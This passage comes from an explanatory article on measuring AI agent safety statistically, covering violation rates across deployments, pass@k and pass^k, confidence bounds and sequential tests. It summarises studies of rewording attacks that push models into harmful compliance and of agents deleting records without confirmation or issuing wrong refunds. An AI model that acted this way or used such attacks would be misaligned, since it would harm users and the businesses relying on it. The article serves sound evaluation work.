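| 100 | 0.05 | 95.1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 60.6% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% | about 1 in 1 million |
| 10 million | 5,000 | effectively zero | about 1 in 1 billion |

A company that runs the agent 10,000 times a day should expect five violations a day and only two or three days a year without one. To have a 99% chance of no violation in 1,000 days, or 10 million runs, it would need an agent with a violation probability 500,000 times lower.

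The last column comes from solving (1 − p)^N = 0.99. When N is large, p is close to 0.01/N, so p must be ten times smaller for ten times as many runs. For any fixed p above zero, the chance of no violation approaches zero as N grows. A claim about a deployment therefore has to state how many runs it covers.

Runs are not always independent. A corrupted log of confirmations might cause forty violations in one day and none for the rest of the week. The expected number is still Np, but days without a violation become more common than the formula predicts. Whether or not the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation is at most Np. So if p is at most one in a billion for every run, the chance of any violation in 10 million runs is at most 1%. But p may rise from one attempt to the next when attempts build on one another, which a later section covers.

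### A limit for every task or for the average task

"The violation probability is at most 1 in 1,000" can mean that the limit holds for every task, or that it holds on average over the tasks the agent receives. If w(t) is the share of runs that go to task t, and p(t) is the violation probability on that task, the two claims are:

for every task t, p(t) ≤ 0.001

Σ_t w(t) × p(t) ≤ 0.001

The office agent's average violation probability of 0.0005 is within the limit, but its probability of 0.005 on clean-ups is not. Meeting the limit on every task guarantees meeting it on average, whatever the mix of tasks, but not the reverse.

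A limit on the average violation probability does very little to constrain rare tasks. If a task makes up a share w of the runs and the average is at most q, the violation probability on that task can be as high as q/w. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, a task that makes up a tenth of the runs could have a violation 1 time in 100, and a task that makes up one run in 1,000 could have one every time. An employee whose job consists of that rarer task would then see a violation in every run, even though the agent as a whole stayed within its limit.

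Common scores are averages too. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for agents. Their main measure of enforcement is the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking the rule. An agent that completes every task correctly and scores 99% may have a 1% risk of breaking the rule on every task, or it may break the rule every time on one task in a hundred.

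A limit for every task also depends on what counts as one task. The figure of 1 in 200 for clean-ups is an average over customers. The probability is zero for a customer whose record has no old flag and 1 in 100 for a customer whose record has one, because the agent then searches by name with probability 20% and, if it does, deletes with probability 5%. Dividing tasks more finely makes the claim stronger but requires testing each kind of task separately.

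### When users or attackers choose the input

Averaging over tasks requires a known mix of tasks. There may be no stable mix if users can send whatever they like and some of them want the agent to do harm. A Markov decision process handles this by leaving the choice of action open. Each state has one or more available actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. Kwiatkowska and Parker call a rule for choosing actions an adversary, and the rule may depend on everything that has happened so far. Once an adversary has fixed all the choices, only chance remains, and the result is an ordinary Markov chain.

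The language model can make the open choices instead of an attacker, as in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025). In one of the paper's tasks, an agent has to cross a grid of slippery ice without falling into a hole, and it moves in its chosen direction only about a third of the time. A program queries the model for a move at every square the agent can reach, using a fixed random seed so that the model always gives the same answer at the same square. These answers turn the decision process into a Markov chain, and a model checker then calculates the probabilities exactly.

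When users or attackers make the choices, a safety limit has to hold for every adversary. In a decision process, P≤0.001[F bad] is true only if no adversary can raise the probability of reaching a bad state above 0.001. The equations are the same as for a Markov chain, except that they use the largest value instead of a weighted average wherever there is a choice.

Suppose the person sending requests to the office agent can choose both the wording and the customer. If a request contains no e-mail address, the agent has to search by name. The tree's probabilities then give the following results.

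| Request | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| Update an address | 0 |
| Clean up a randomly chosen customer's duplicates | 1 in 200 |
| The same, without an e-mail address | 1 in 40 |
| The same, for a customer whose record has an old flag | 1 in 20 |

The worst request is 100 times as dangerous as the average run. An attacker who chooses at random among these requests cannot do better than one who always sends the worst, because random choice gives an average of the four figures.

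If the attacker can also reply to the agent, the search for the worst case must cover replies as well as requests. In the flagged state, the agent asks for confirmation 70% of the time. Suppose the attacker's most harmful reply is a "yes" that refers to a different record, after which the agent deletes the flagged one 10% of the time. Working backwards from that reply, the flagged state has a violation probability of 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.12. The worst request has the same probability, about 1 run in 8, compared with 1 in 2,000 in ordinary use.

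The worst case covers only the actions included in the decision process. If someone can hide instructions inside a customer record and the process has no action for this, the calculated maximum may be too low. The maximum can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes an attacker who knows which records have old flags and how the agent reacts. In an office of a dozen trusted employees, an average over their actual requests may be a better guide.

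Nobody can list every possible prompt for a real language model, so Kapoor and colleagues define the probability of harmful text for one fixed prompt, then take the highest such probability among the prompts an attacker has tried within a given budget. They tested small open models on 100 harmful requests, counting only the more probable continuations. When the models always chose the most probable token, they refused every request. With sampling, the probability of harmful text for the original requests was 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. For the worst of 18 known ways of rewording each request, it was 0.907 for Qwen and 0.782 for Mistral. Mistral was about fifty times as likely as Qwen to produce harmful text without an attack, but Qwen did worse under attack. A safety ranking based on unmodified requests can therefore be wrong for an agent that strangers can write to. Even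 the figures under attack are only lower limits on the worst case, since an attacker may find a rewording that works better.

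## What pass@k and other multi-run scores show and hide

Most agent evaluations report a success rate, and few report a violation probability. Those that run each task several times usually combine the results into pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Both measure success, so an agent can score well on either while regularly breaking a safety rule.

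### Where the two scores come from

The usual way of calculating pass@k comes from tests of code-writing models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's Codex 164 programming problems and checked its programs with unit tests, which compare a program's output with the right answer. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. A version with further training solved 77.5% when it had 100 attempts at each problem and needed only one to pass.

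Earlier researchers had generated exactly k programs per problem and counted the problems with at least one correct program, which gives noisy results. Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this formula over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 3 successes in 10 runs, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

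Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate of pass@k. Suppose a task has a true success probability of 1/2, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and a tester runs it twice. The tester sees no successes a quarter of the time, one success half of the time and two successes a quarter of the time. This method gives estimates of 0%, 75% and 100% in these three cases, which average 62.5% when weighted by their probabilities. The unbiased formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%.

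*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents that use tools to change orders or flight bookings, with a language model playing the customer. It introduced pass^k because a company needs such an agent to handle every request correctly. For a task with c successes in n runs, pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. An agent built on GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of its runs on retail tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

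Both formulas require complete, independent runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) criticizes software that treats the unit tests of a single program as if they were separate runs. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, although it is one failed attempt.

### A 99.9% score and a 40% chance of a violation

Suppose a company tests a less careful version of the office agent on one clean-up request. The agent completes the clean-up without a violation in 50% of runs, deletes a record without confirmation in 5%, and fails harmlessly in the other 45%, for example by giving up. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation in k runs is 1 − 0.95^k, by the formula in the previous section.

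| Runs (k) | pass@k | pass^k | At least one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 40.1% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 64.2% |
| 100 | effectively 100% | effectively 0% | 99.4% |

As the number of runs grows, pass@k and the chance of at least one violation both approach 100%. About 40% of ten-run tests contain both a success and a violation, and pass@10 counts them all as solved.

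This happens because pass@k depends only on the best run. Chen and colleagues point out that the score can be read as the result of an all-knowing judge picking the best of k programs. That is reasonable for programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment like the one they built, because a bad program can be thrown away. But an agent's bad run may already have changed the company's database. If the office runs the agent ten times on live data and keeps the best result, a record deleted in the fourth run is still gone.

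Tuning an agent for pass@k can also make it less safe. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature rises with k. For one of their models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes attempts more varied, which raises the chance that at least one is correct but also the chance that one includes an improbable action. In the first section's example, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 raised the probability of "delete" from 0.5% to 5%.

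### Runs that pass despite a violation

So far, a successful run has meant one without a violation, but a published score may not use that definition, depending on how runs are judged. τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can pass even if the agent broke the policy by returning an order without the customer's explicit confirmation.

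The office agent's rule has the same form. If the agent deletes a real duplicate without asking, the final database is exactly what the employee wanted, and a judge that checks only the database marks the run as a success. An agent that never asked for confirmation could therefore get perfect pass@k and pass^k scores.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, banking and consulting. Even with the right final answer, a run fails if the agent makes an extra change, such as modifying the wrong customer's record. However, Li and colleagues dropped tasks whose checks depended on which tool calls the agent made along the way, so an agent that made the right change before getting the required confirmation might still pass.

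Reading the whole run avoids this problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check complete conversations and tool calls from τ-bench for violations, including unauthorized changes and failures to verify a customer's identity. This can find the unconfirmed return that τ-bench's own check misses, but the result depends on the language model's judgment.

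Another option is to count a run as successful only if it is also safe. Jiang and colleagues tried this with three coding agents, scanning their programs for seven insecure patterns, and no agent's score changed. The unchanged scores are weak evidence that the programs were safe, because a program with one of the seven patterns still passed the scan.

### Harmless and harmful failures in one score

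Pass^k treats all failures alike, so it is not a safety score, though it can look like one because a high pass^k is harder to get than a high pass@k. An agent that fails in 1% of runs has a pass^10 of 90.4%, whether it fails by refusing a legitimate request or by deleting a record. In the table above, pass^10 would still be 0.1% if the 5% of runs with a violation became harmless failures.

Thinkingbox shows how much single-run and pass@k scores can hide about reliability. Li and colleagues ran every model 20 times on each task, so pass^20 is the share of tasks on which all 20 runs succeeded. Claude Opus 5 fell from 66.50% on a single run to 47.53% on pass^20, and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, fell from 57.37% to 17.60%. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.35% of tasks (its pass@20) but succeeded on all 20 runs for only 10.93%.

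None of these figures shows what went wrong in the failed runs, so Li and colleagues sorted the failures by their most prominent feature. In one category, the agent looked up the right information but never made the required change. In another, it made a wrong change, such as updating the wrong record. The second kind is usually worse, because a customer who did not get a refund can ask again, but a company may not notice that it refunded the wrong person.

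Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same pass@1 success rate, 66.50% and 65.36%. But wrong changes made up 2.0% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 8.3% of GPT-5.4's, or about 0.7% and 2.9% of all runs, a fourfold difference that pass@1 does not show. These figures measure harm only roughly because each failure got just one label. Most failures of both models were labeled as mishandled tool errors, a broad category that may include some harmful runs.

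Harmless failures can also lower pass^k. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The strictest score requires four correct answers to each of the four variants, or 16 in total. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strictest score. All five scored 100% when one correct answer out of 16 was enough.

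A single failure sharply lowers the strict score. If a question's six answers are all correct, its estimated pass^4 is 100%, but if one is wrong, the estimate falls to C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%, and the whole family's score drops by the same factor. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because a model has no good reason to refuse such questions. That makes sense for a test of usefulness, but it means a model can lower its pass^k by being more cautious.

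### Averages over tasks

An average violation rate of 1% can describe two very different agents. Repeated runs of each task can distinguish agent A, which has a 1% violation probability on every task, from agent B, which always violates the rule on 1% of tasks and never on the others.

| Test | Chance of a violation, agent A | Chance of a violation, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One run of a random task | 1% | 1% |
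| 100 runs of one random task | 63.4% | 1% |
| One run on each of 100 random tasks | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Another run of a task that has just produced a violation | 1% | 100% |

The two agents have the same single-run score, but agent B looks far safer when a tester runs one random task 100 times, since 99% of such tests are clean.

The third row shows how to use a limited number of runs. To find out whether an agent ever violates the rule, testers should spread the runs over many tasks. This works equally well for both agents, while repeating one task will usually miss B's problem. Once testers find a violation, they should repeat that task. A second violation suggests an agent like B, and the company can avoid the problem by fixing or blocking one kind of task, while an agent like A needs a more general remedy.

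Benchmark success rates suggest that real agents lie between these extremes. If GPT-4o had succeeded with probability 61% on every retail task in τ-bench, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. Its actual pass^8 was about 25%, so the agent must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Similarly, if Kimi-K3 had succeeded with probability 57.37% on every Thinkingbox task, its pass^20 would have been less than 0.01% instead of 17.60%.

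Failures can be concentrated in a single variant of a question. In one family of questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three combined. When one of the top 12 models failed any variant in a family, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly on every run. If violations follow the same pattern, a clean result on one wording of a request is weak evidence about a close variant. The pattern may be stronger in these results than in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed.

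### Counting violations instead of successes

A more direct score is the probability of a violation within k runs. The same formula estimates it, with the number of runs that contain a violation, v, in place of the number of successes:

violation within k runs = 1 − C(n − v, k) / C(n, k)

For the less careful office agent, the true value at k = 10 is 40.1%. This score gets worse as k grows, as a measure of accumulating risk should. It also ignores harmless failures, so succeeding more often improves it only if the agent also violates the rule less often.

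This estimator works poorly when the test contains no violations. If v = 0, the fraction equals 1, and the estimate is zero for every k up to n. The shortcut also gives zero, even for k larger than n, because 1 − (1 − 0)^k is zero for any k.

The original office agent has a violation probability of 1 in 2,000 per run, so a test of 200 runs is clean 90.5% of the time. After a clean test, the estimated chance of a violation within 200 runs is zero. In the other 9.5% of tests, the estimate is 100%, because the only way to choose 200 runs from 200 is to take them all, including any with a violation. These estimates average 9.5%, the true value, so the estimator is unbiased, although no individual test comes close to that value. The useful result after a clean test is an upper bound on the violation probability, which the next section derives.

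Rabanser and colleagues' study puts violations in a separate score. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on two benchmarks, running every task five times. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. Their safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of the tasks with violations),

where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. They left this score out of their overall reliability score, because an average over several qualities could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

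Their overall score includes consistency, which doesn't measure safety. For each task, consistency of outcome is (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate. This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, so an agent that wrongly deleted the same record every time would be perfectly consistent.

The safety score can also hide how severe an agent's violations are, because it multiplies frequency by severity. An agent with high-severity violations on 1% of tasks gets 0.99, and so does an agent with low-severity violations on 4%. Under this scoring, wiping a database could never count for more than four low-severity violations. Rabanser and colleagues also publish frequency and severity separately, which lets a reader tell the two agents apart.

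The most recent models committed far fewer violations in the test. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same project, adds that severe violations persist and that wrong charges and refunds are the most common problem. The test was likely to reveal only fairly frequent violations. It ran each model five times on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had passed a check for errors, for a total of 130 runs per model. An agent that breaks a rule once in 2,000 runs would show a violation in only about 6% of such tests.

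### Are three samples per prompt enough?

*The Instability of Safety*, which first appeared in December 2025, recommends at least three samples per prompt for "95% reliability". It tested four small models on 876 harmful requests, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the label (refusal, partial answer or compliance) varied across the 20 settings. A revision from October 2026 adds that one sample is enough under greedy decoding and that higher temperatures need more than three, though its conclusion still gives three as the minimum.

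Reliability here means agreement with the majority. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the most common label among three samples matched the most common label among all 20 for 95.1% of the requests, compared with 92.5% for a single sample. This agreement shows how well a few samples capture the model's usual response, but a safety test also has to detect whether the model sometimes complies.

The two questions give very different results. The table assumes that the model either refuses or complies and that the three samples are independent.

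| Probability of compliance | Majority of three samples is "refuse" | All three samples are refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64.8% | 21.6% |
| 20% | 89.6% | 51.2% |
| 10% | 97.2% | 72.9% |
| 5% | 99.3% | 85.7% |
| 1 in 200 | over 99.9% | 98.5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

In every row, the model usually refuses, so "refuse" is the correct majority label. As compliance becomes rarer, three samples give this label more reliably, but they are also more likely to miss compliance altogether. At a compliance probability of 10%, the majority label is right 97% of the time, but nearly three-quarters of tests contain only refusals. Three samples are therefore enough to describe typical behaviour but far too few to rule out a violation on a particular prompt.

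In the same data, at least one of the 20 responses complied for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. Among these, the median expected number of tries a user would need to get a compliant response was two. This group leaves out most of the combinations that rarely comply, because a request with a 1-in-200 chance of compliance has a less than 10% chance of getting at least one compliant response in 20 tries.

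In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models on about 225 prompts from an established safety benchmark. He first ran each prompt three times at temperature 0, as a benchmark might, and then 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. In the three-run test, 81.7% of the combinations of model and prompt had no failures. With more runs, some of these combinations failed intermittently, and the failure rates of models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two.

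Broadwater took the most samples at the lowest temperature, while *The Instability of Safety* recommends taking the fewest there. At temperature 0, responses vary little, so one sample is usually enough to identify the majority response. But a tester looking for deviations from the majority needs more samples if those deviations are rare.

His conclusion that small samples systematically underestimate the failure rate holds for the number of prompts with at least one observed failure, which can only grow with more samples, but not for the average failure rate. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, three samples usually show no failures but sometimes show one or more, and the observed rate averages 5% over many such tests. Three samples on each of 225 prompts can therefore give a fair estimate of the average rate on those prompts, even though they cannot identify which prompts are risky.

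Broadwater also reports that most estimates settled after about 20 to 50 samples. That figure depends on how common the failures are. In his first experiment, which used a single model, about 5.5% of responses at temperature 0 were failures, so 50 samples would contain two or three on average. If the office agent has a 1 in 200 chance of a violation each time it runs a clean-up request, the first 50 runs will all be clean 78% of the time. The estimate then stays at zero and looks settled, although it is wrong.

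### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testers may want to know what happens after far more attempts than they can run. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied attackers who keep rewording a harmful request until the model complies. The study covered 159 requests, three automated attack methods, two models and two judges. The researchers used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

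Two simple calculations err in opposite directions. The first assumes that every request has the average success rate, which overestimates the share of requests that succeed at least once. For example, Agent B's average violation rate of 1% would imply at least one violation on 63% of tasks after 100 runs each, but the true figure is 1%.

The second calculation uses each request's observed success rate. It underestimates the share because it sets the success probability to zero for every request with no observed success. A request with a success probability of 1 in 1,000 will probably show no success in 100 attempts, but it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues used this calculation as their baseline, and its predictions were off by an average of 12.04 percentage points.

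Their own method estimates how success probabilities are distributed over the requests. It assumes a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities between 0 and 1, and chooses the curve that best explains the number of successes observed for each request. A request with no successes then counts as one with a low but unknown probability. If S(N) is the share of requests that succeed within N attempts, the prediction is

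1 − S(N) ≈ (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α.

The exponent α comes from the fitted curve. A small α means that many requests have probabilities close to zero, so the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks slowly. Suppose 80% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3. With ten times as many attempts, the remaining 20% is multiplied by 0.1^0.3, or about one half, so the predicted share that succeeds within 1,000 attempts is about 90%.

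The average error of this method was 1.66 percentage points. In one of the harder cases, the measured share was 92.6%; this method predicted 89.4% and the baseline 77.2%. The study also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against one model, an attack that was less successful than another on a single attempt overtook it by the fifteenth, so comparing them on one attempt per request would have misidentified the more dangerous one.

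The prediction applies only to the requests, attack method, model and judge that produced the data. It also assumes that every request has some chance of success, so that S(N) approaches 100% as attempts accumulate. This would be wrong for an agent whose tools make some of the harmful actions impossible. The method also needs some successes to fit its curve. These experiments had many, with between 72% and 100% of requests succeeding within 1,000 attempts, but 100 runs of the office agent will usually contain no violation.

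## How many clean runs a safety claim needs

Testers need 299 clean runs to be 95% confident that the violation probability p is below 1%, and about 3 million to be 95% confident that it is below one in a million. Both figures assume independent runs, a test size fixed in advance and a judge that makes no mistakes. Agent tests often break at least one of these assumptions, in which case the same number of clean runs supports a weaker claim.

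### The limit after a clean test

As in a deployment, n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers first choose α, the largest chance they will accept of passing an agent whose p is too high. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean test has probability α:

(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

With α = 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence, 100 clean runs give a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%.

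The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln α. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/n. For 100 runs that is 3%. The shortcut slightly overstates the limit for small tests. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a protocol for evaluating AI systems, found no false admissions among 20 components and reported an upper limit of 13.9%, where the rule of three gives 15%.

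Solving for n gives the number of clean runs needed to support a given limit.

| Claim about p | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| Below one in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

The 95% means that an agent with a p of 1% or more fails a 299-run test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that an agent which passed has a 95% chance of having a p below 1%, because that also depends on how likely a low p was before the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) therefore also calculates how far a clean result shifts the odds. It takes 138 clean prompts to double the odds that an agent's harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, and 458 to multiply them by ten.

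A clean test is weak evidence about rates below its limit. An agent that breaks its rule in 1 run in 500 passes a 300-run test 55% of the time, and the office agent, at 1 in 2,000, passes it 86% of the time. A test that allows no violations also fails many agents that meet the limit. The office agent's rate is half the 0.1% limit, but it completes 2,995 runs without a violation only 22% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need a rate of about 1 in 28,000.

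*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) reports this problem with robot skills, which had to succeed in at least 95 of 100 trials without a single safety abort. Of the twelve development campaigns that reached 95 successes, five failed only because of aborts. The researchers retested four borderline campaigns on 300 new layouts. One that had failed because of a single abort had an abort rate of essentially zero on the retest, while two others had rates of 3% to 4%. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% would pass the original test 37% of the time.

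These calculations are impossible if a report gives only "0%". *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. One came from repeated runs of a single task and another counted tasks scored by pass@30, so neither denominator was a number of independent runs.

### Tests that contain violations

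The Clopper–Pearson method extends this limit to tests that found violations. For a test with v violations in n runs, the upper limit is the value of p at which n runs would contain v or fewer violations with probability 5%. When v = 0, this gives the formula above. Many published intervals are two-sided and allow 2.5% at each end, so their upper limit for 0 violations in 100 runs is 3.6% instead of 2.95%.

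Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, use two other bounds. Hoeffding's bound adds a fixed margin to the observed rate:

p ≤ v/n + √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

The margin of the empirical Bernstein bound shrinks when the results vary little from run to run. The table compares the three upper limits for a test of 3,000 runs at α = 5%.

| Violations | Observed rate | Clopper–Pearson | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
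|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% | 0.41% | 2.48% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.54% | 2.51% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.67% | 2.58% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% | 1.04% | 2.81% |

Hoeffding's margin is so wide because it must cover even an event that happens half the time, which varies far more than a rare one. It would take about 1.8 million clean runs to bring Hoeffding's limit down to 0.1%, compared with 2,995 for the exact calculation. The bound is still useful for results other than "clean" or "violation", such as severity scores between 0 and 1, which Clopper–Pearson cannot handle.

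Testers can allow some violations if they plan a larger test. To support a 0.1% limit on the violation rate, they need about 4,740 runs if they allow one violation, 6,290 if they allow two and 7,750 if they allow three. Before the test starts, they have to decide how many violations to allow.

### Statistical model checking

A model checker can calculate whether P≤0.001[F bad] holds only if it has the agent's transition probabilities, and nobody knows these for a real agent. Statistical model checking instead estimates the answer from sampled runs. According to *Statistical Model Checking* in the manual for the model checker PRISM, the method generates many random paths, checks the property on each one and combines the results into an approximate answer.

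*Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) showed how to control the chance of a wrong verdict. The method needs only a way to generate runs, not a model of the system. Each property must have a time limit so that every run can be judged after finitely many steps. For an agent, such a property could be "no unconfirmed deletion within 200 tool calls".

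No test of reasonable size can reliably distinguish a p of 0.0999% from one of 0.1001%. Younes and Simmons therefore put an indifference region around the limit, where either verdict is acceptable. For a limit of 0.1%, the company might want to pass agents at or below 0.05% and fail those at or above 0.15%, with at most a 5% chance of error in each case.

They then use a test that Abraham Wald published in 1945, which checks the evidence after every run. It keeps a ratio that starts at 1: the probability of the results so far if p were 0.15%, divided by their probability if p were 0.05%. A violation multiplies the ratio by 3, and a clean run multiplies it by 0.9985/0.9995, which is slightly less than 1. Testing stops with a pass when the ratio falls to 1/19 and with a fail when it reaches 19. (The 19 is 95% divided by 5%.)

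An agent with no violations passes after 2,942 runs. Each violation adds about 1,100 clean runs to the requirement, and an agent with three violations in its first 350 runs fails. The office agent, with a violation rate of 0.05%, would need roughly 5,900 runs on average. A fixed-size test with the same error rates would need about 10,500. But Wald's test has no maximum length, and an agent whose rate lies inside the indifference region takes longest, around 8,000 runs on average.

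Such tests are slow with agents. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applied statistical model checking to a simulated population in which a language model controlled one member. Twenty simulations took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds without the language model. At that speed, 2,995 runs one after another would take over two weeks, and 3 million would take 42 years. The slowness may be one reason the approach is rare. Among the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only ProbGuard treated safety as a probability.

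### Retesting and stopping early

The 5% error rate of a fixed-size test applies only to a single test of the planned length. Suppose a team requires 300 clean runs from an agent that violates its rule in 1 run in 500, and starts again from zero after each violation. The agent passes within three attempts 91% of the time. Even an agent with a violation rate of 1%, which should fail a single 299-run test 95% of the time, passes within ten attempts about 40% of the time.

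A team that changes its agent after each failed test can still end up with an unsafe agent that passes by chance. Each unsafe version has up to a 5% chance of passing, so a team that tests twenty of them may well see one pass. A reader who hears only about the last test can't tell whether earlier versions failed.

Extending a test has a similar effect. Suppose testers plan 2,995 runs, see one violation, and continue to 4,740 because one violation is acceptable in a test of that size. If they see a second violation, they continue to 6,290, and after a third to 7,750. An agent with a p of exactly 0.1% would pass each of these tests on its own about 5% of the time. Its chance of passing rises to 7.6% if the testers allow one extension, 9.4% if they allow two and 10.8% if they allow three. With no limit on extensions, the agent would eventually pass with probability one.

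*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives this loss of guarantees under "optional stopping" as the reason for a newer family of methods. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys these methods, whose error rates hold no matter when or why the testers stop. They measure the evidence against a hypothesis as the money a gambler would have won by betting against it in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true (*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, 2026).

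Here the hypothesis is that p is at least 0.1%. The gambler starts with 1 euro and bets as if p were 0.02%. Each clean run multiplies the money by 0.9998/0.999, a gain of about 0.08%, and each violation multiplies it by 0.02/0.1, a loss of 80%. On average, the gambler breaks even if p is 0.1% and loses money if p is higher. In either case, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 euros is at most 1/20, by a theorem known as Ville's inequality. The testers can therefore check after every run and pass the agent as soon as the money reaches 20 euros.

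Under this scheme, an agent passes after 3,743 clean runs, or after about 5,750 runs if one has a violation. With no violations, a test that can be stopped or continued at will therefore requires about 25% more runs than the fixed test. The gambler can also change the bet between runs, as long as each bet is placed before the run. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses bets of this kind to decide when a model has given the same answer often enough, because Wald's guarantee was not designed for hypotheses that shift with the data.

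The number of clean runs needed still depends on the choice of bound. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples responses to a prompt until an interval for the violation probability lies entirely above or below the limit. The interval is a widened version of Hoeffding's, and by its formula, showing that the probability is below 0.1% would take about 3.4 million clean responses.

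### Many runs of a few tasks

Runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so they carry less information about other tasks than the same number of runs on different tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. They study success rates, but the same calculation applies to violation rates. With M tasks drawn at random and N runs of each, the variance of the average observed rate is

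v/M + q/(NM)

where v is the variance of the true rates between tasks and q is the average variance between runs of one task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both.

The within-task correlation ρ is v/(v + q), the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. Substituting it into the formula gives

(v + q)/(NM) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the variance for NM independent runs. The bracket, called the design effect, is the factor by which clustering increases that variance. Thirty prompts with 100 runs each and a correlation of 0.3 have a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 98 independent ones. If all 3,000 are clean, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent runs would give. More runs of the same prompts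 would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to at most 30/0.3 = 100 independent runs.

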